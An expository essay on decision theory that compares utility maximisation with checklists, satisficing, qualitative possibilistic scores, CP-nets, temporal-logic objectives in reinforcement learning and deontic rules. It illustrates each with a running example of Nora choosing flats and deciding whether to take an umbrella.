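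Conversely, if an agent maximises a utility function and every menu is finite, some checklist produces the same choices. For example, a checklist can find the largest of several numbers by using the property "at least z" for every fraction z, in any order. A fraction lies between any two different numbers, so after finitely many properties only the largest remains. (Debreu's theorem uses reference options the way this checklist uses fractions.) With an infinite menu, such as all the numbers from 0 up to the square root of one half, the checklist may keep getting closer to the best option without ever isolating it.

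Nora's lexical ranking of flats by exact commute and then rent has no utility function, so no such checklist can reproduce it, even though checklists resemble lexical priority. Only finitely many questions can come before the first one about rent, and these cannot distinguish every pair of different commutes. The checklist would therefore rank some pairs of flats by rent even though one had a shorter commute.

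### Rules that maximise nothing

A checklist judges each option separately, whereas other rules compare options with each other. Suppose Nora compares flats two at a time on three attributes and prefers the one that is better on more of them.

| Flat | Rent | Commute | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | €900 | 30 minutes | 40 m² |
| K | €1,000 | 40 minutes | 60 m² |
| L | €1,100 | 20 minutes | 50 m² |

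A renter compares three flats in pairs and prefers whichever is better on at least two of rent, commute and size. J beats K on rent and commute, K beats L on rent and size, and L beats J on commute and size. Her preferences form a cycle even though she never makes a mistake or changes her mind, so no utility function can represent them. If she instead counted how many fixed standards each flat met, every flat would have a score and there would be no cycle. May (1954) argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* that utility theory cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately, because it requires transitivity.

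An analyst could still force the problem into an optimisation. Colorni and Tsoukiàs, in *What is a decision problem?*, hold that this is possible for any formal decision problem, though the analyst may first have to drop some inconsistent comparisons. Dropping Nora's preference for L over J would put J on top, and dropping one of the other two comparisons would put K or L on top instead, so the answer depends on which comparison the analyst drops.

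Choosing in two stages can also produce a cycle. In *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, Manzini and Mariotti study agents who first discard every option that another available option beats on one criterion, then choose among the rest by a second criterion. In their example, an arbitrator has to pick one of three allocations, X, Y or Z. She first discards any allocation if another available one is better for somebody and worse for nobody, then uses fairness to choose among the rest. Z beats X on the first criterion, which doesn't rank either of the other pairs. She considers X fairer than Y, and Y fairer than Z. Offered two allocations at a time, she therefore chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

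Suppose a decision-maker choosing between two options picks X over Y and Y over Z because they are fairer, but Z over X because it makes nobody worse off. When all three are available, she first discards X because of Z, then picks Y over Z because Y is fairer. If Z becomes unavailable, she switches from Y to X, even though she would not have chosen Z. Manzini and Mariotti call this an entirely reasonable way to decide, and it is hard to disagree. It departs from ordinary maximisation only because her first criterion, that nobody is made worse off, leaves some pairs unranked.

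Two-stage rules rule out some patterns of choice. If an agent picks Y from the pair X and Y, and also from the pair Y and Z, then neither X nor Z can eliminate Y when all three are available, so the agent must pick Y again. Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit a two-stage rule exactly when they satisfy a general version of this condition and a weakened form of the weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose someone chooses steak when the menu has only steak and fish, and also when it adds a long list of pizzas. Under the weakened axiom, that person does not choose fish when the menu has steak, fish and only some of those pizzas.

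They cite high rates of cyclical choice to show that such rules are worth studying. In a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 64% of participants chose cyclically among three options at least once. In a 2001 experiment by Thomas Waite, every grey jay preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the one raisin to the three. But raw counts for people include slips, and cycles were rare in Birnbaum's data once he corrected for slips, so the 64% is weak evidence about how many people follow two-stage rules.

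### Taking the first option that is good enough

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning that they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop. Suppose Nora takes the first flat she sees that costs at most €1,250 and is at most an hour from work. Her original flats A, B and C all qualify. If she always views flats in alphabetical order, she chooses as if she preferred A to B and B to C, so a utility function fits her choices. If the agency shuffles the list, she may take A one day and B the next.

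A function that gives 1 to every acceptable flat and 0 to the rest would be consistent with all these choices, but it would not predict which flat she takes. It also would not represent her preferences, since she prefers B to A and would say so if she had seen both.

Mandler and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the properties on a checklist to stay the same from menu to menu. Their example is a shopper who looks first for cameras on the top shelf, and so may buy different cameras from two shops with the same stock. We could still use a utility function if we counted the same camera on different shelves as different options, but most shoppers don't care which shelf a camera is on.

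### A form of expected utility that fits any preferences

Under a broad enough definition, even choosing by cyclic preferences counts as maximising. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, prove that every preference relation on acts fits a generalised form of expected utility. Their form allows values such as "likely" and "terrible" in place of numerical probabilities and utilities, other operations in place of multiplication and addition, and almost any relation in place of "greater than" for comparing the totals.

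They prove this by letting every outcome be its own utility and every event its own probability. "Multiplying" an event by an outcome means pairing them, and "adding" means collecting the pairs in a list. If Nora signs for flat A while the tram line is still in doubt, the expected utility of doing so is the list "line opens, short commute; line does not open, long commute". This list fully describes the act. We then define one list as greater than another whenever Nora prefers the first act to the second, so she maximises generalised expected utility whatever her preferences are.

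The method fails only if an agent distinguishes between acts that have the same outcome in every state. If the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry, we can't represent a preference for a red umbrella over an equally effective blue one.

This generality has drawbacks. An agent's probability function is unique in Savage's theorem, but here many representations fit the same preferences. "Greater than" need not be complete or transitive, so there may be no greatest value to choose, as with flats J, K and L, each of which has a lower value than one of the others. And because any preferences fit, we can't use the theory to give advice or make predictions. The same is true of Shah's utility functions over whole histories. Chu and Halpern regard the generality as an advantage, since they want a common framework to which they can add conditions one at a time. They show which restriction on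 the framework corresponds to each of Savage's conditions. If we want transitive preferences, for instance, we can require "greater than" to be transitive.

Representing a decision rule as utility maximisation is harder than representing a single set of preferences. A rule turns an agent's beliefs and tastes into preferences, so the representation has to work for everyone who uses the rule, without altering their beliefs or tastes. Chu and Halpern show in *Great Expectations. Part II* that many well-known rules can be represented this way. One is to choose the act with the best worst outcome. To represent it, we give every possible event a value of 1, let multiplication by 1 leave utilities unchanged, and replace addition with taking the minimum. An act with possible utilities of 7, 3 and 5 then has a "sum" of 3, the utility of its worst outcome.

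A rule fails the test if it distinguishes between acts to which the generalised formula must give the same value. Suppose an agent is certain that either state 1 or state 2 holds, but has zero confidence in each of the three states individually. One act pays 1, 2 and 3 in the three states, and another pays 3, 2 and 1. Under both acts, the agent has zero confidence in each payment, so the formula must give them the same value. But the Choquet rule, which uses the agent's confidence in getting at least a given amount, values the first act at 1 and the second at 2, because the agent is certain that the second pays at least 2. The formula can reproduce this rule only if we replace the agent's numbers with others in the same order.

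### Whether utilities are real

Even an ordinary utility function doesn't show how the agent decides. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't make it one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, while his preferences stay the same. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger and believes a certain plan would do it, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. A representation theorem would still assign him his old beliefs and desires.

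Many economists would not see this as an objection, because they treat utilities and probabilities only as a summary of preferences. On this "as if" reading, Holmes has the utilities that fit his preferences, whatever is going on in his head. Realists instead hold that beliefs and desires are mental states that exist apart from preferences and help to cause them.

Realists need to explain which features of a representation correspond to something in the mind. Zynda, in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000), showed that preferences that fit expected utility also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose Nora gives the tram line an even chance of opening, and flat A is worth 10 to her if it opens and 6 if it does not. The flat's expected utility is 8. Now multiply each of her probabilities by 9 and add 1. Her confidence is 5.5 that the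 line will open, 5.5 that it will not, and 10 that one or the other will happen, so her degrees of belief no longer add up. But if we also change the formula, subtracting each utility once after multiplying, flat A scores

(5.5 × 10 − 10) + (5.5 × 6 − 6) = 72.

This is nine times its old score. The same is true of every other option, so the ranking does not change.

*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* offers the realist reply that these are two notations for the same beliefs. Similarly, we could measure length on a scale where we multiply the numbers for two rods, instead of adding them, to get the number for the rods joined end to end, and the rods would be no different.

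Other alternatives attribute different beliefs and values to Nora. Suppose she gives the line only a 25% chance of opening, but outcomes are worth twice as much to her if it opens and two-thirds as much if it does not. Flat A then scores 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 4, which is 8 again, and every other act also keeps its score. On this description Nora is more pessimistic about the tram, but her preferences between acts are the same. A realist can say that the two descriptions differ, but needs evidence other than those preferences to find out which is true of her.

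Meacham and Weisberg think that such evidence has to come from psychology, and that psychology does not suggest a tight link between preferences and beliefs. For example, many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk.

The distinction also affects the claim that a rational agent ought to maximise expected utility. Suppose we could measure how strongly Nora wants each flat, and found 10 for B, 8 for A and 0 for C. In the earlier ballots, she was indifferent between A and a 60% chance of B with C otherwise, so she prefers a 70% chance of B to A. This preference is consistent with all the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions, even though her average strength of desire is only 7 for the 70% ballot, compared with 8 for A. She maximises the average of the utilities we inferred from her choices, not the average strength of her desires,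 and the conditions give us no reason to call that a mistake.

The philosopher Samir Okasha argued in 2016 that the realist reading describes people better, but that the normative use of decision theory requires the "as if" reading. Nora's case supports the second point. An agent who satisfies the conditions already maximises expected utility if utility only records her preferences, but if utility is the strength of her desires, a further argument is needed to show that she ought to maximise its average.

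### The case for simple rules

Nora's choices from finite menus cannot show whether she calculates utilities or works through a checklist, since both methods can produce the same choices. The difference matters more to Nora, who has to do the work. Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Todd defend simple rules as "fast and frugal", suited to people who are short of time, knowledge and computing power, and contrast them with the "demonic rationality" of maximising utility. Mandler and colleagues reply that checklists are a fast and frugal way to maximise utility. Both descriptions can be correct, because Gigerenzer and Todd describe the steps a person takes, while Mandler and colleagues describe the resulting choices.

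A simple rule can save effort when searching for a flat. Suppose a flat can be worth anything from 0 to 100 to Nora, with every value equally likely, and each viewing costs her 2. If she takes the first flat worth at least 80, she needs five viewings on average and gets a flat worth 90 on average, so she gains 80 after costs. If she instead fixes the number of viewings in advance and takes the best flat she sees, she does best with six viewings but gains only about 74.

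Satisficing does better here, but only because Nora has set the right standard. That standard is 80, the point at which another viewing would add exactly 2 on average, but calculating it requires knowing how the values of flats are distributed. If she guesses and holds out for 95, she will on average need 20 viewings and gain only 57.5.

Gigerenzer also argues that simple rules can be more accurate than complicated ones, because a person who ignores a piece of information cannot misjudge its importance. Suppose each extra point of storage space adds 0.1 to the value of a flat for Nora, but she has lived in so few flats that her estimate of this effect is typically off by 0.3. For a flat with one point more storage than average, ignoring storage gives a squared error of 0.1², or 0.01, while using her estimate gives an average squared error of 0.3², or 0.09. She would need about nine times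 as much experience to reduce her typical error to 0.1, where the two methods tie. A letting agency with records of thousands of tenants may have enough evidence to do better by including storage.

Simple rules do not remove the need for trade-offs either. The doctor has to answer only two questions about each child, but someone has to set the cut-offs at two days and three years. Stricter cut-offs would slow the spread of resistance but leave more sick children without the drug, so whoever sets them has to decide how much of one harm to accept to avoid the other.

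## Deciding by logic: goals, priorities and constraints

Nora is about to leave home on a cloudy morning and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. She could reason from a few sentences:

- Cloudy mornings normally turn rainy.
- If it rains and I have no umbrella, I will get wet.
- An umbrella will keep me dry, but I will have to carry it.
- I want to stay dry and I want my hands free, but staying dry matters more.

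She concludes that it will rain and that she should take the umbrella. This procedure is logic-based because she derives her choice from sentences about facts and goals. Other sentences can state prohibitions, such as "never take a colleague's umbrella without asking".

Then she hears a forecast of sunshine. She withdraws her conclusion and leaves the umbrella at home, although none of her premises has turned out to be false. Classical logic doesn't allow this, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when we add more. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, survey the "nonmonotonic" logics that do allow it. In Yoav Shoham's version, we rank possible situations, for instance by how normal they are, and accept whatever is true in all the most normal situations that fit what we know. The forecast changes her conclusion because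 the most normal cloudy mornings turn rainy, while the most normal ones with a forecast of sunshine stay dry.

An expected utility maximiser would also change her mind if a forecast lowered the chance of rain, but Nora has given no probabilities or utilities. Whether her choices still meet the three conditions depends on the kind of sentences she uses.

### Ranked goals and ranked certainty

Amgoud and Prade (2012), in *Using arguments for making decisions*, work through an umbrella example they credit to Craig Boutilier. They rank states of the world by plausibility and outcomes by how well they meet the goals. Both rankings use a scale from 0 to 1, but only the order of the numbers matters. Plausibilities don't have to add up to 1, but at least one state must have a plausibility of 1.

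Suppose that before the forecast, rain has a plausibility of 1 and dry weather 0.4. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 1, staying dry with an umbrella 0.7, and getting wet 0. To find an option's pessimistic score, we take the larger of the outcome's utility and 1 minus the state's plausibility for each state. The score is the smallest of these values.

| Option | If it rains | If it stays dry | Score |
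|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | larger of 0 and 0.7 | larger of 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leave it | larger of 0 and 0 | larger of 0.6 and 1 | 0 |

Nora takes the umbrella. Suppose the forecast then lowers the plausibility of rain to 0.2 and raises that of dry weather to 1. Leaving the umbrella now scores 0.8 and taking it still scores 0.7, so she leaves it.

We can also calculate an optimistic score by taking the smaller of plausibility and utility in each state, and then the largest of the results. Before the forecast, this gives 0.7 for taking the umbrella and 0.4 for leaving it. An optimist would leave it only if the plausibility of dry weather rose above 0.7.

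Either score gives a complete and transitive ranking because it assigns each option one number. If the scale has only a few levels, Debreu's form of continuity can fail, as it did when Nora cared only whether her commute was at most thirty minutes.

The bigger drawback is that many options get the same score. Suppose the café next to Nora's home lends out umbrellas when it rains. Relying on the café is as good as taking her own umbrella if it rains, and better if it stays dry, because her hands are free. But before the forecast, both options have a pessimistic score of 0.7. *Relationships between qualitative and quantitative scales for aggregation operations* traces this problem to the scale, which can't sort decisions into more classes than it has levels, and people can handle only a few levels.

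Some decision theorists break ties in the pessimistic score with the optimistic one, as *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012) explains, but here both options also have an optimistic score of 0.7. A rule called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the lowest entries in the two options' rows, then the next lowest if those are equal. Nora's own umbrella has entries of 0.7 and 0.7, and the café has 0.7 and 1, so the café ranks higher.

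We can get the same ranking by adding up penalties, say 1 for an entry of 0.7 and 100 for an entry of 0. The café then has a total penalty of 1, her own umbrella 2, and going without 100. A severe penalty must be so large that mild ones can never add up to it. Fargier and Sabbadin (2003), in *Qualitative Decision Under Uncertainty*, showed that refining the pessimistic and optimistic scores to remove such ties produces special kinds of expected utility.

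Using these scores still requires trade-offs. In this example, Nora takes the umbrella exactly when the plausibility of rain is above 0.3, the priority of keeping her hands free. She must therefore compare how plausible rain is with how much she minds carrying an umbrella. Amgoud and Prade assume that she can put both on one scale. *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption* (2013) examines what is possible without a common scale.

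### Representation theorems for qualitative scores

Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, present a theorem by Didier Dubois and colleagues that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's. A lottery now gives each prize a plausibility instead of a probability. An agent's preferences between such lotteries fit the pessimistic score if and only if they meet four conditions:

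1. They are complete and transitive.
2. If every prize is at least as plausible in one lottery as in another, the first lottery is no better than the second.
3. Replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good.
4. Every lottery is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst prizes in which the best has a plausibility of 1.

The third condition is weaker than independence because it covers only indifference. A strict preference can disappear in a mixture, as Nora's preference for free hands did when she compared the café with her own umbrella. The fourth condition has the same role as the Archimedean condition. For the optimistic score, we reverse the second condition and, in the fourth, give the worst prize a plausibility of 1.

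Giang and Shenoy object to the second condition because it implies that a lottery whose best and worst prizes are both fully plausible is no better than the worst prize for certain. If rain and dry weather were both fully plausible, Nora would have to consider leaving her umbrella no better than a certain soaking. They propose giving each lottery two numbers, one for the best prize and one for the worst, and prove a theorem that includes the pessimistic and optimistic scores as special cases. On their scale, a lottery whose best and worst prizes are both fully plausible is better than the worst prize for certain.

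Other theorems, in the style of Savage, derive the plausibilities from preferences between acts. Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013), in *Qualitative Decision Theory with Sugeno Integrals*, prove one for a broader class of scores. The value of an act is the highest level for which the agent's confidence in getting at least that level is no lower than the level itself. This value is a kind of median, whereas expected utility is an average. All these theorems assume that preferences are complete and transitive, so they cannot be used to justify either condition.

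### Desires with other things equal

People often state what they want without ranking their goals. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991), in *A Logic of Relative Desire*, interpret "I want to stay dry" as a preference for being dry over being wet, all else being equal. They assume that preferences are transitive, but not that they are complete.

If Nora wants to stay dry and wants her hands free, the best of the four possible outcomes is to be dry with free hands, and the worst is to be wet while carrying a broken umbrella. But her two desires do not determine whether it is better to be dry with an umbrella or wet with free hands, which is the choice she faces if she knows it will rain. Doyle and colleagues prove that, in general, a set of independent desires ranks one outcome above another only if the first meets every desire that the second meets. With ten yes-or-no desires there are 1,024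 outcomes, and the desires rank only about 11% of the pairs.

They also considered a stronger reading, on which any outcome where Nora is dry is at least as good as any outcome where she is wet. If both desires are read this way, she must be indifferent between being dry with an umbrella and wet with free hands. With more desires, all outcomes that meet some but not all of them would be equally good. The weaker reading instead leaves some of these outcomes unranked. Nora can rank her two by adding that she wants to be dry more than she wants free hands.

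Splitting a goal into parts can change what it means. Suppose Nora wants to wear both her rubber boots, but would rather wear neither than only one. "Wearing both boots" is then one of her desires, but "wearing the left boot" is not, since it makes things worse when she isn't wearing the right one. Planning programs often split goals this way, and Doyle and colleagues show that a program that does so may act against the preferences behind the goal.

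Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, which Boutilier and others developed, let a preference depend on other choices. Suppose Nora prefers having an umbrella to having none. She prefers shoes to boots if she has an umbrella, and boots to shoes if she doesn't. She can find the best outcome by choosing the umbrella first and then the footwear, which gives her an umbrella and shoes. If she also prefers a rucksack to a handbag, the network cannot rank some pairs of outcomes, such as umbrella, boots and rucksack against umbrella, shoes and handbag.

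CP-nets can be very compact, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) explains. Thirty yes-or-no features give more than a billion outcomes, but if the preference about each feature depends on at most two others, the network needs at most 120 lines. When the dependencies contain no loops, the best outcome is easy to find by working through the features in order of dependency. Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder. Judy Goldsmith, Jérôme Lang and colleagues proved in 2008 that this is PSPACE-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size.

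### Goals about a whole future

Nora can use a prohibition as a filter, ruling out every option that breaks it and choosing among the rest by some other method. This is simple when she knows what each option will lead to. But if every option carries some risk of breaking the prohibition, she has to decide how much risk to accept, as the court did with the risk of convicting an innocent person.

One alternative is to choose the option most likely to obey the rule. Researchers do this for goals written as formulas in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) give the example of a pole that must always stay upright in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*. An agent with such a goal maximises the probability that its whole future satisfies the formula. This is the same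 as maximising expected utility when futures that satisfy the formula have utility 1 and all others have utility 0. The agent's preferences between lotteries over futures are therefore complete and transitive, and satisfy independence and the Archimedean condition.

But small changes to a future can make this utility jump. Suppose Nora's goal is never to lose her umbrella, and we count two futures as close if they are identical for a long time before they diverge. A future in which she keeps the umbrella forever is worth 1, and one in which she loses it is worth 0, even if that happens after a million days. A future worth 0 can therefore be arbitrarily close to one worth 1, so Debreu's form of continuity fails.

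This failure matters in practice for an agent that has to learn from experience. Suppose Nora leaves her umbrella at work every day in one of two stands. One is perfectly safe, but in the other there is a one-in-a-million chance each day that someone takes the umbrella. If she always uses the safe stand, she is certain to meet her goal. If she always uses the other, she is certain to lose the umbrella eventually. But if she first tests each stand for 1,000 days, replacing the umbrella if necessary, she has only about a 0.1% chance of learning which is which. Longer tests don't solve the problem, because the risk could be smaller still.

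Yang and colleagues use pairs of environments like this to prove their main result. They ask for a guarantee that a learner will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy after a number of trials that we can calculate in advance without knowing the environment's probabilities. A temporal-logic goal allows this guarantee if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether the agent has met the goal. This condition holds for "never lose the umbrella this month" but not for "never lose the umbrella".

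An agent that discounts the future doesn't have this problem. If each day with the umbrella is worth 1% less than the day before, the safe stand is worth 100 and the risky one about 99.99, so choosing the wrong stand hardly matters. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, prove that when there are finitely many states and actions, continuity is enough to guarantee that a goal can be learned. Continuity here means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a date after which nothing can change the value of a future by more than that. They also show that some discontinuous goals are learnable.

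Extra knowledge can also help. If Nora knew that the risky stand loses at least one umbrella in a thousand, she could test one stand for 5,000 days. If it were the risky one, the chance of seeing no loss would be less than 1%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) notes that guarantees for temporal-logic goals usually rely on facts like this, which the agent rarely knows. For goals of eventually reaching some state, it offers a learning method that, with probability 1, produces only optimal policies from some point on, though nobody can calculate that point in advance.

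### Obligations and arguments

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, usually starts from a ranking of possible situations by how ideal they are. An act is obligatory if Nora performs it in all the best situations open to her, and permitted if she performs it in at least one of them. Other versions start from explicit commands. If the only command is "don't take a colleague's umbrella without asking", Nora may use her own umbrella, borrow one with permission or get wet, and the command doesn't rank these options.

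Assigning a utility of 1 to permitted acts and 0 to forbidden ones would make Nora indifferent between all the permitted acts, which the command does not imply. It would also make all violations equally bad, although someone who takes an umbrella without asking should at least return it afterwards.

Some rules about what is permitted can't be represented by a ranking of the acts. Suppose the office keeps umbrellas for everyone, and the rule is never to take the last one. If a red and a blue umbrella are left, Nora may take the blue one, but if only the blue one is left, she may not. This violates property alpha, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. Sen makes the same point with the last apple in a fruit basket. A utility function can account for Nora's choices only if taking the blue umbrella when it is the last one counts as a different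 outcome from taking it when another is left.

Commands can also conflict. Suppose Nora must keep a client's documents dry in the rain and must not take a colleague's umbrella without permission. If the only umbrella belongs to an absent colleague, she can't obey both commands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories based on a single ranking of situations struggle with such conflicts. Theories that keep the commands separate can represent the conflict, but Nora also needs a priority between the commands to resolve it.

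Argument-based methods identify the arguments for and against each act and which of them survive objections. If arguments for two acts survive, both acts are defensible, and without further information neither ranks higher. Amgoud and Prade rank the acts by giving each argument a strength that depends on how certain its premises are and which goals it leaves unmet.

After the forecast, the best argument for leaving the umbrella is that the weather will stay dry, so Nora will meet both goals. This argument's strength is 0.8, the certainty of dry weather. The best argument for taking the umbrella is that it will certainly keep her dry, but taking it leaves the lesser goal unmet, so this argument's strength is 0.7. These strengths equal the pessimistic scores. Amgoud and Prade prove that the two methods always agree when the facts are consistent with each other and so are the goals. An advantage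 of using arguments is that Nora can explain her choice.

### Lehmann's attempt at a single theory

Lehmann wanted one theory to include both expected utility and at least some qualitative rules. His agent ignores relatively infinitesimal differences in utility, and its preferences are complete and transitive but need not satisfy independence or the Archimedean condition.

He replaces independence with the requirement that a strict preference survive mixing with a third option unless that option "overrides" the preferred one. One prize overrides another if it is better and, in any lottery between the two, replacing the lesser prize with something even worse makes no difference. He weakens the Archimedean condition similarly. He proves that, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, preferences meet his conditions exactly when they maximise his kind of expected utility with positive utilities.

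He also shows how to represent a version of maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Let ε be an infinitely small positive number, and suppose that getting wet is worth −1, carrying an umbrella −ε, and staying dry with free hands −ε². If the chance of rain is 10%, leaving the umbrella is worth about −0.1, which is infinitely worse than −ε, so Nora takes the umbrella. She does the same at any chance of rain that isn't zero or infinitely small. Between two options that could each leave her wet, she picks the one less likely to do so, whereas strict maximin would treat them alike.

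These utilities are negative, so Lehmann's theorem doesn't cover them. In ordinary expected utility theory we could add 2 to each, but here that would change Nora's preferences, because carrying an umbrella (2 − ε) and having free hands (2 − ε²) would count as equal. Lehmann's theory also requires ordinary probabilities and complete preferences, so it doesn't cover plausibility rankings or agents with preferential gaps.

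### What translation preserves

When the set of options is finite, it is easy to translate between logical procedures and utility maximisation without changing the choices. If a logical procedure ranks the options completely and transitively, some utility function represents that ranking, and a checklist can reproduce any utility maximiser's choices from finite menus. The translation is harder when the ranking is incomplete, the outcomes are risky or the time horizon is infinite.

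Suppose Nora wants to stay dry and wants free hands, but has not ranked the two goals. Assigning 2 points to the first and 1 to the second agrees with both desires, but adds a priority she never expressed. Using a set of utility functions instead would leave the goals unranked.

Under risk, an exact translation into expected utility may not exist. The pessimistic score ranks relying on the café and taking her own umbrella equally. But an expected utility maximiser who assigns dry weather any positive probability and would rather have free hands must prefer the café. Fargier and Sabbadin's translation therefore works for refinements of the score that break such ties.

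Translating a temporal-logic goal into rewards has to preserve the best policies even when nobody knows the probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. Nora has the same problem if she wants to buy exactly one umbrella. Suppose she gets a fixed reward for each day at home and another for each trip to the shop, and she maximises her long-run average daily reward. If she buys one umbrella and then stays at home, that average equals the reward for a day at home, just as it would if she never went to the shop. So no choice of rewards makes buying one umbrella the only best policy.

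Letting the reward depend on a small memory solves this. A "reward machine" could record whether Nora has bought no umbrellas, one or more than one so far, and give her a reward of 1 for each day on which the recorded number is one. The paper proves that every temporal-logic goal can be translated this way. It also cites an earlier proof that no general translation into discounted rewards is possible. Even with the memory, an agent can be sure of learning the best policy only in the limit.

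Translating priorities into a utility function can preserve every choice but lose the reasons behind them. Suppose Nora's priorities are to keep her suit dry and then to have free hands. Omar's are to keep his suit dry, then to keep his phone dry, and then to have free hands. Each would carry the phone in the suit pocket, so the suit and the phone always get wet together. Nora and Omar therefore rank all the outcomes in the same way, and one utility function represents them both.

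Now suppose both change into old clothes and stop caring about the suit. Nora leaves the umbrella at home, but Omar takes it to protect his phone. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their shared utility function. A related theorem by Fenrong Liu, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows that some ways of deleting a priority do not correspond to any change in a standard class of changes to the ranking alone.

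Utilities are sometimes easier to revise than a strict list of priorities. If Nora has a bad shoulder one morning, she can slightly lower the utility she assigns to carrying an umbrella, which adjusts all her trade-offs at once. With a strict list, she can only move having her hands free above staying dry or leave it below.

Neither logical nor numerical descriptions are always shorter. A CP-net can replace a table of a billion utilities, but so can thirty numbers if each feature adds a fixed amount of utility. Suppose instead that an option is acceptable if it meets at least 16 of 30 goals. With utilities, we count the goals it meets. If we list every sufficient combination of goals using only "and" and "or", we need more than 145 million combinations. A logical language that can define intermediate steps or count directly avoids this. But the more arithmetic we add, the more the logical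 description resembles the utility calculation.

Both approaches can involve hard computations. Deciding whether any plan satisfies a list of logical constraints is NP-hard, and so is choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit.

Logic also has a problem when general rules conflict. Nora's rules might be that cloudy mornings normally turn rainy and that mornings with a sunny forecast normally stay dry. On a cloudy morning with a sunny forecast, she has to know which rule takes precedence. Pigozzi and colleagues report that Doyle and Wellman found that no universal logic for such reasoning is possible. Doyle and Wellman treated each rule as a voter that ranks the possible conclusions, then applied Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable requirements. Nora can still trust the forecast over the clouds,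 but she has to add that priority herself.
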